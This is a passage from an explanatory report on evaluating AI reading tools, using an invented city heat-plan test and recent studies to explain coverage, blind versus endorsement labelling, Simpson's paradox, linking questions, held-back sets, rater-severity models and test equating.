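Ratings of whole answers can also miss problems with the sources. Reviewers of the Icelandic service flagged at least one cited source in 35% of the web answers, mostly as untrustworthy. Answers with flagged sources addressed the question about as often as the others (90% compared with 93%) and did not differ significantly in how well they read. The reviewers' overall opinion partly reflected the problem, since they considered 47% of these answers publishable, compared with 81% of the others. A tool that reads only the heat plan avoids this problem, but one that also searches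 the web needs a separate rating for its sources.

### Measuring coverage

*DOCKET* measures agreement and coverage together. LLMs read each proposed rule and predicted the points the public would make. Another LLM then compared these with the most similar points in the real comments. The ranges in the table cover five LLMs, with and without instructions to write as particular kinds of commenter.

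| What happened to the models' points | Share |
| --- | --- |
| They agreed with or opposed a real commenter's point | 21–33% |
| They were on the same topic as a real comment but made a different point | 55–63% |
| They had no similar counterpart among the comments | 8–17% |

The benchmark's agreement rate ranges from 43% to 66% across the models. It covers only the first row, which makes up about a fifth of the best-scoring model's output.

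*DOCKET* can also measure what the models left out, because the comments provide an independent list of points to check against. The models made 27% to 60% of the points that people had made. The list is an imperfect standard, since some comments are surely wrong or unimportant, and *DOCKET* doesn't claim that the comments are right.

Coverage is also easy to inflate, because a tool that writes more will mention more. GPT-4o-mini covered 27% of the points people made when it wrote one set of comments, and 54% when it wrote separately as seven kinds of commenter, such as an industry representative and a labor union. But it also wrote nearly four times as much, and the share of its points that matched one of theirs stayed at about 21%. A city that measured only coverage would reward long answers, so it should also report how many points the tool made.

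The models also hedged. In 18% of cases where a model took a position on a real commenter's point, it argued both for and against that point within the same set of comments. This lowered its agreement rate in *DOCKET*, because some of its arguments counted as opposition. In an endorsement test, hedging could raise the agreement rate, because someone who thinks the volunteer rota is adequate and someone who thinks it isn't might both accept an answer that presents each view sympathetically.

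To measure coverage for the heat plan, the city needs a list of important points before anyone reads the tool's answers. Suppose one evaluator lists 20 points and another lists 15, with 10 on both lists, for a total of 25 different points. If the tool's answers address 14 of them, its coverage is 56%, whatever the agreement rate.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both evaluators missed. The second evaluator named half of the first one's points. If she also found about half of everything that matters, the full list would have around 30 points, of which five are on neither list. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations from repeated catches. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but colleagues tend to think of the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Official guidance on what a heat plan should contain,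 or a list by someone from another city, would help find what local staff overlook.

If there is no time for lists, the form can include the question "What important point is missing?" after each answer. This is better than nothing, but the tool's answer may already have narrowed what the evaluator considers.

### Checking labels with and without showing them

An LLM assigned the labels behind *DOCKET*'s figures, so the researchers checked samples by hand. One check used an endorsement design, in which an annotator saw the model's label and said whether it was right. The sample contained about ten items from each of eleven steps in the analysis, such as identifying what kind of organisation sent a comment. The annotator upheld 97 of 102 labels (95%) and was unsure about two others.

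A separate check used 52 pairs of points, with one point in each pair written by a model and the other by a person. Someone labelled how the two points in each pair were related without seeing the LLM's label. The labels matched for 86.5% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.80.

The gap between 95% and 86.5% can't be attributed to seeing the label, because the first check covered eleven tasks, some of them easier than comparing two arguments. Only one task appears in both checks and allows a direct comparison. When the label was visible, the annotator upheld it in all seven cases of that task. But if the true rate were 86.5%, seven out of seven would still happen by chance about 36% of the time, so this comparison can't show whether seeing the label made a difference either.

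Another blind check tested an LLM's classifications of whether agencies had adopted commenters' wording in their final rules. An annotator reviewed 70 cases without seeing the LLM's labels. The LLM had labelled 51 of them as direct adoption, and the annotator agreed on 80% of these. The annotator also found borrowed wording in most of the other 19. An endorsement design, in which the annotator reviewed only the 51 reported adoptions, would still have produced the 80% figure but would not have revealed the cases the LLM had missed.

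## Comparing agreement rates when the questions have changed

A city that tests its AI tool once will probably test it again after the developer updates it. By then, someone will usually have added, reworded and dropped questions, so the agreement rate can rise even if the tool's answers are no better.

Suppose the heat plan's 72% agreement rate comes from a test in January. In June, the same five evaluators rate the answers that a new version of the tool gives to a revised set of 30 questions, and the agreement rate is 81%. The June test is invented, like the rest of the example.

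### More easy questions

| | January | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text questions | 48 of 50 ratings agree (96%) | 93 of 100 (93%) |
| Judgement questions | 60 of 100 (60%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| All questions | 108 of 150 (72%) | 121 of 150 (81%) |
| All questions, with January's mix | 72% | 68% |
| All questions, with June's mix | 84% | 81% |

Overall agreement rose by nine points, even though it fell for both kinds of question. It rose because the June test has 20 text questions instead of 10, and evaluators accept nearly all the answers to those. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

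To remove the effect of the mix, an analyst can calculate the rate for each kind of question and combine the two with fixed weights. Text questions made up a third of the January test, so the comparable figure for June is:

⅓ × 93% + ⅔ × 56% = 68%

Using June's mix for both tests raises January's rate to 84% and leaves June's at 81%. With either mix, the tool looks three or four points worse in June. The choice of weights can matter more in other cases, so the city should choose them before anyone sees the results, ideally by counting how often its staff ask each kind of question.

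The two declines could easily be due to chance. Even if all the ratings were independent, the difference between 60% and 56% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The city therefore can't conclude that the tool got worse, but it has no evidence of an improvement either.

Reweighting also corrects only for differences that the analyst has labelled. If the January judgement questions asked whether the plan's budget is enough, and the June ones ask whether the plan is clearly written, the June questions are probably easier, but a single rate for "judgement questions" won't show this.

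### Dropping unpopular answers

People who revise a question set often start with the questions that went badly. If they remove questions whose answers evaluators disagreed with, the agreement rate for the remaining questions will be higher, partly by chance.

Suppose all twenty judgement answers are equally good, and any practitioner has a 60% chance of agreeing with each one. If five practitioners rate each answer, some answers will by chance get five "agree" marks and others only one or two. The chance of getting two or fewer is about 32%, so the city would drop about six of the twenty. The other 14 would average 3.6 "agree" marks out of five, or 72%. But they are no better than the six the city dropped, and if other practitioners rated them, agreement would return to 60%.

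The effect on the whole test is almost as large. With the ten text questions included, dropping six judgement questions would raise overall agreement from 72% to about 82%. With fresh ratings, agreement would fall to 75%, and the remaining three-point gain over the original 72% would come from the higher share of text questions.

Real answers differ in quality, so dropping the least popular ones also removes some bad answers. If half the judgement answers had an 80% chance of an "agree" and half had a 40% chance, average agreement would start at 60%. The answers that were kept would show 78% agreement, but about 70% in a new round of ratings. Eight points of the rise would therefore be luck. The other ten would persist, but they would come from the city no longer asking questions that the tool answers badly.

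Developers can produce the same effect without changing the questions. If they try ten equally good prompts, each with a true agreement rate of 60%, and collect 100 ratings for each, the highest-scoring prompt will show between 67% and 68% agreement on average. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse, because the top scorer in a contest tends to have been lucky as well as good. They found in simulations and in experiments with a standard benchmark that reporting the winner's score can overstate performance enough to change which setup someone would choose.

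### Evaluators who know the tool better

Ratings can change because the evaluators have changed, even when the questions and the tool are the same. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency who look for sexual offences that the same person may have committed. The analysts tried an AI tool that ranks past crimes by how likely they are to be linked to a new one. They used it on up to three series of real crimes, one per session, and filled in questionnaires after each.

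Ratings of the tool's usefulness, ease of use and related qualities rose in the second session and again in the third. The tool hadn't changed, so Woodhams and colleagues attribute the rise to growing familiarity.

Other explanations are possible. Everyone worked on the cases in the same order, starting with the most complex one, which may have made the tool seem harder to use. Two of the six analysts missed the last session, so its average describes a different group. The questionnaires also asked about the experience of using the tool, and practitioners could find a tool easier to use without agreeing with more of its answers.

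The missing analysts do affect another result. To check the tool's suggested links, analysts opened a table of offenders' behaviour that doesn't depend on the AI's predictions. They kept it open for an average of 2.5 minutes each time in the first session, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues attribute the small final decline to familiarity too. But among the four analysts who attended every session, the average fell from 2.2 minutes to 1.2 and then rose to 1.6. The published averages show a final decline only because one of the absent analysts had kept the table open for unusually long periods.

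Training evaluators can also raise agreement. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports how often seven reviewers matched a reference standard in two rounds of about 400 judgements each, with feedback in between. Six improved by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh got slightly worse, and the researchers removed that person from the final panel. Average agreement among all seven rose from 73.6% to 77.4%, while the remaining six averaged 78.8% in the second round. The rise from the original panel's first round to the final panel's second is therefore 5.2 points, of which 1.4 came from removing one person.

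In the heat-plan test, familiarity could make the June ratings more accurate, for example if fewer evaluators rate the plan instead of the answer. It could also make evaluators check the answers less. Evaluators who noticed in January that the tool often overlooks the annexes may look for that mistake in June. The agreement rate would rise in some of these cases and fall in others, even if the tool had not changed.

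### When the question was at fault

Some questions are bad, and disagreement is one of the best ways to find them, so keeping every question forever isn't a good solution. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to revise a checklist called GRoLTS. It has 21 yes/no questions about how fully a research paper reports a type of statistical analysis that sorts people into groups by how they change over time. Five LLMs applied the checklist to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that human experts had already assessed.

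Average agreement between the LLMs and the experts ranged from about 10% on one question to nearly 100% on others. The 10% is much lower than coin tosses would produce, which suggests that the LLMs and the experts were answering different questions. The checklist question was whether a paper included plots "for each model", meaning each statistical model its authors had tried. The LLMs often said yes if they found one plot, while the experts required a plot for every model.

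Van der Kuil and colleagues revised the checklist with advice from eight experts.

| Problem | Original question | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial reporting could count as a yes | Does the paper give the number of cases in each group for each model? | Separate questions about the final model and about all the models tested |
| Vague wording | Does it include information about the distribution of the variables? | The same question with examples, such as tests of whether the data follow a normal distribution |
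| A condition that readers had to interpret | If the goal is to classify cases, does it report entropy (a measure of how clearly the groups separate)? | Does it report entropy? |
| Persistent ambiguity, and few papers that met the criterion | Does it include plots for each model? | Dropped |

Agreement on the worst questions rose from 10–20% to roughly 40–60%. On the PTSD papers, Fleiss' kappa for the five LLMs and the human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Kappa between the best model, GPT-5 mini, and the expert rose from 0.52 to 0.73.

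Some of this rise comes from selection, since the researchers dropped four questions, including the one with 10% agreement. Removing one such question from a set of 21 that averages 70% would alone raise the average to 73%. The researchers also matched the experts' old answers on the PTSD papers to the new questions where they could, rather than having the experts assess the papers again. But an expert's "no" to the original question about group sizes doesn't show whether the paper gave group sizes for the final model. Kappa was also about 0.60 on 69 papers about education and delinquency, but the study doesn't report results for those papers with the original checklist, so this result can't show how much the revision helped.

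More agreement on individual questions didn't always make the total scores more useful. The revision brought four of the five LLMs' rankings of the PTSD papers closer to the experts' ranking. GPT-5 mini had the highest agreement on individual questions, but the correlation between its ranking and the experts' fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

The Stockholm Environment Institute's pilot of its AI Reader involved even more rewording. To find out what makes policies succeed, Kappe and Dzebo (2025, *Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?*) wrote 46 questions to ask about evaluations of national policies. They analysed four documents both by hand and with the tool. Their initial questions were broad and often produced generic, repetitive answers or none. Over about ten runs per document, they made the questions more specific, defined terms, and added examples of what the tool should and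 shouldn't extract.

The AI Reader and human coders reached 85% agreement after this rewording, but the researchers had reworded the questions to match the human analysis of those four documents, and they measured agreement on the same four. Agreement on a fifth document would probably be lower. Answers were also only 69–90% consistent between runs, depending on the document. Kappe and Dzebo suggest running each document twice to catch unusual results, but if the two runs differ, the difference doesn't show which one to believe.

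Both studies had good reasons for rewording questions, and the city will too. It should change a question if the evaluators' comments show that they understood it in different ways, and keep it if they understood it and thought the tool was wrong. The reason for a change should be one that someone who has never seen the ratings would accept, such as "two people could read this differently" rather than "only two of the five agreed".

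### Linking questions

The simplest way to make two versions comparable is to repeat some questions word for word. These linking questions show whether agreement changed when the wording stayed the same.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking of AI companies, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the 100 indicators and the scoring thresholds from 2023 so that readers could compare the two years. The average score rose from 37 to 58, but much of the rise came from letting companies submit information they hadn't published before.

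Wan, Klyman and colleagues report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the average then fell to 40. They conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but they had also changed the indicators substantially and scored some companies for the first time. Six of the companies scored in both years lost between 2 and 37 points. The newcomers can't explain those losses, but the new indicators might, since they may have been harder to satisfy. Matters that both editions covered provide better evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

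Suppose the city had kept 12 linking questions in June, four text and eight judgement.

| | January | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linking text questions | 19 of 20 ratings agree | 19 of 20 |
| Linking judgement questions | 24 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| All 12 linking questions | 43 of 60 (72%) | 41 of 60 (68%) |
| The other 18 questions | 65 of 90 (72%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |

The whole rise comes from the 18 questions that changed. Unlike reweighting, this comparison doesn't require sorting questions into kinds, so it works even if the new questions are easier in a way nobody labeled.

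The linking questions should resemble the full test, with the same share of judgement questions and a similar range of difficulty. If the city keeps only questions that had high agreement in January, their agreement rate will tend to fall in June, for the same reason that agreement on the surviving answers fell from 72% to 60%. The city should therefore choose the linking questions before seeing the January ratings, or at random.

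Comparisons are better when the two sets of questions share more items. Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results in a Nonequivalent Groups Design*, found that bias in comparing exam versions tended to grow as the shared part became shorter. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* simulated overlaps between 18% and 40% of an exam. Twelve shared questions out of 30 is 40%, the top of that range.

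A question's answer can change while its wording stays the same. If the city lowers the threshold for opening its cooling centres from 32°C to 30°C, "At what temperature does the city open its cooling centres?" has a new answer, and an evaluator may remember the old one. The tool should analyse the January edition of the plan for the linking questions, or the city should exclude any linking questions that the new edition affects. The city should set the rule for excluding questions before it collects the ratings. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) applies such a rule to question banks that change over time, leaving out shared questions whose statistical estimates aren't stable. Its method doesn't require each remaining question to keep exactly the same difficulty, as long as the set as a whole does.

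### A held-back set

Linking questions become less useful once the developer has seen them, because it can adjust the tool until those 12 answers are good. If it does, the agreement rate on those questions will be a poor guide to the rate on the rest.

The city can keep some questions and their ratings from anyone who works on the tool. In January, an official in the audit office could write ten extra questions, have the current version answer them, and collect ratings of the answers. In June, the new version would answer the same ten questions. If agreement rises on the questions the developer has seen but not on the withheld ones, the developer has probably tuned the tool to the test.

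Zhang and colleagues propose a more elaborate version for automated benchmarks. After a developer has finished searching for good prompts, their method fixes a shortlist and repeatedly splits questions that the search never used into two parts. It uses one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to measure performance. Averaging over many splits makes the result depend less on a lucky split. A city with 150 ratings has too little data for this, but it can follow the same principle by using separate sets of ratings to choose a prompt and to report how good it is.

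The Stockholm Environment Institute used a held-back set in the next stage of its project. Dzebo and Kappe (2026), in *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*, trained software to sort the AI Reader's summaries into categories such as "effective" and "partially effective", then tested it on summaries from documents they hadn't used for training. Keeping whole documents apart matters because summaries of the same document resemble each other. But each of the nine tests had only 67 to 102 summaries, so a measured accuracy of 79% for policy effectiveness was compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 69% to 86%.

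Held-back questions also become less useful over time, because evaluators see them, talk about them and may complain to the developer about a particular answer. The city can move a few into the open set after each round and write new ones to replace them, but there is a limit to how many good questions it can write about a single heat plan.

### Rating old answers again

Linking questions can't separate a change in the tool from a change in the evaluators. To distinguish the two, the city can save the January answers and mix some in with the new ones in June, without telling the evaluators which are which.

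On the eight linking judgement questions, agreement fell from 60% in January to 55% in June. Suppose the evaluators also re-rate the January answers in June and accept only 20 of 40 (50%). They have become ten points stricter, perhaps because a hot week in May exposed problems with the volunteer rota. By the June standard, the new answers do five points better than the old ones. This suggests that the tool got slightly better, not slightly worse as the raw comparison suggested, although with 40 ratings either five-point difference could be chance.

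Forty extra ratings would take each evaluator about 13 minutes, at the PASTA lawyers' pace. The main difficulty is that evaluators may recognise an answer they rejected in January and reject it again to be consistent. They may also compare the two answers to the same question, and a mediocre answer looks better after a bad one. Placing the two answers far apart in the form can reduce this effect. So can showing each evaluator only one of them, although with five evaluators that leaves two or three ratings per answer.

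The city could also show both answers side by side and ask which is better. This way, people can often see differences that are too small to change an "agree" into a "disagree". But a preference doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, so it can't replace the agreement rate.

### A version log

None of these comparisons is possible if nobody remembers what changed. A log can be a simple table that somebody fills in whenever they alter the test. For June, it might include these invented entries:

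| Change | Reason | Consequence for comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Does the plan address outdoor workers?" became "Does the plan contain any measure specifically for outdoor workers?" | Evaluators disagreed about whether a brief mention was enough | Treat it as a new question |
| Removed a question about the reserve budget | None of the evaluators had seen the budget | Recalculate the January rate without it |
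| The developer switched to a newer language model | Routine update | Compare the linking questions |
| The form now hides the tool's reasons until evaluators have judged the conclusion | To reduce anchoring | Don't compare rates on judgement questions unless evaluators rate old answers again on the new form |

The last entry is easy to forget because neither the tool nor the questions changed. The log should also record the edition of the plan, the prompts and settings, the order of the questions, and which evaluators took part. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) asks for a similar record for AI benchmarks, including the exact model, the tools it could use, who or what judged the answers, and the computing limit for each answer.

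The text of Dzebo and Kappe's report gives an average accuracy of 90% across nine variables, but the figures in its table average about 85%. For "agenda-setting", the text gives 100% and the table gives 79.7%. The text may describe an earlier or later version of the software than the table does, but readers have no way to find out.

### A model for version, question and evaluator

When the questions, the evaluators and the tool all change a little, a statistical model can estimate the effect of each. A simple one for the heat plan is:

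log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = θ − δ − ρ

*P* is the probability of an "agree", θ is the quality of the tool's version, δ is the difficulty of the question, and ρ is the severity of the evaluator. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *P* between 0% and 100% whatever the three terms add up to.

For example, suppose an average evaluator (ρ = 0) has a 60% chance of agreeing on a typical judgement question and a 96% chance on a typical text question. For an evaluator with a severity of 1, those chances would be 36% and 90%. The same severity lowers the chance of agreement by 24 points on the judgement question and 6 on the text question, which matches the intuition that even a harsh critic has to accept a correct page number.

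In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a more detailed model of this type to 6,312 ratings of news summaries. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems, on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and coherence. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, and one mostly avoided the ends of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed how some systems ranked.

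For the model to work, the city needs some questions that appear in both versions and some evaluators who take part in both rounds. If five new people rate 30 new answers to 30 new questions, a higher agreement rate could mean a better tool, easier questions or more lenient evaluators, and no calculation could separate these explanations. Within a round, every evaluator should also rate some of the same answers as the others.

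Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also tried to add a term for the AI system, which corresponds to the tool's version here, but couldn't estimate it even with a large dataset. This was probably because their model already had a term for the quality of each summary. Each summary came from one system, so they couldn't tell how much of its quality was due to the system. The heat-plan model avoids this problem because it has terms for questions, which both versions of the tool answer, instead of individual answers.

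It also assumes that a better version of the tool is better by the same amount on every question. If the June version improved on staffing and got worse on medical risk, θ would average the two changes and hide both.

A common refinement is a mixed model, which treats the questions and evaluators as samples from larger groups. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) compared such models with simple averages on AI benchmarks. They also used the mixed models to estimate how difficult each question was and how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, emphasises that anyone evaluating an AI system should say whether they mean accuracy on the fixed set of questions or on questions of that kind in general. With only five evaluators, the city would have little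 basis for estimating how much practitioners in general vary in strictness.

### What test equating offers

Exam boards have dealt with changing questions for decades. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of a student who takes a college admissions test twice and scores higher the second time. The student may have learned more or had easier questions. Equating converts scores from one version of a test so that they mean the same as scores from another. *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) describes equating as essential for any testing programme that keeps producing new editions and needs scores to keep their meaning.

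Kolen describes three methods:

- Mean equating adds or subtracts a constant. If one version is five points harder on average, everyone who took it gets five more points.
- Linear equating also adjusts for how spread out the scores are, so the correction can be larger for strong candidates than for weak ones.
- Equipercentile equating matches ranks. If 70% of candidates score below 64 on one version and below 61 on the other, 64 and 61 count as the same score.

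Mean equating is simple enough for the heat-plan test. In January, agreement was about the same on the linking questions as on the whole test (72%). In June, it was 12 points higher on the whole test (81%) than on the linking questions (68%). The June questions were therefore about 12 points easier, and June's 81% corresponds to about 69% on the January test. This is close to the 68% from reweighting, which suggests that the mix of text and judgement questions explains nearly all the difference in difficulty.

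The other two methods need many candidates, because the spread and ranking of scores can't be worked out from just one. In the heat-plan test, the candidate is the tool, and the five evaluators are closer to examiners. One version of the tool was tested in January and another in June, so each test had only one candidate.

The city's groups of practitioners are far smaller than what this field considers a small sample. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Equating With Randomly Equivalent Groups* (Livingston and Kim, 2010) tested methods on groups of 50 to 400 people per version, and Cambridge Assessment's simulation also started at 50. For even smaller groups, *Small-Sample Equating With Prior Information* (Livingston and Lewis, 2009) proposed using information from earlier equatings of other tests. A city that has tested its tool twice has no earlier equatings to use, although cities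 that shared their ratings might eventually build up some.

The city could create more candidates by having several AI tools answer both sets of questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of benchmark questions in this way. Having every LLM answer every question is much easier than having every student do so, and computers can mark the benchmark answers. But people have to rate the answers about the heat plan, so ten tools answering 30 questions in each of two versions would need a total of 3,000 ratings from the five evaluators.

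Even ten tools might not be enough. Costa examined seven AI systems that had results on two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 21% larger on the new version, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. With seven systems, the comparison could reliably detect only an increase of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% increase would have taken about 31 systems, though fewer might be enough if they covered the full range of scores.

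For the heat plan, the small number of ratings limits the comparison as much as the small number of tools. The drop on the 12 linking questions has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the equated 69% is just as uncertain. The city would need about 350 independent ratings in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 70% on judgement questions, but the eight linking questions of that type provide only 40. It can learn more from individual changes. If the same evaluator rejected an answer in January and accepted the new one in June, the city can read both answers and her comments to see whether the tool corrected a mistake.
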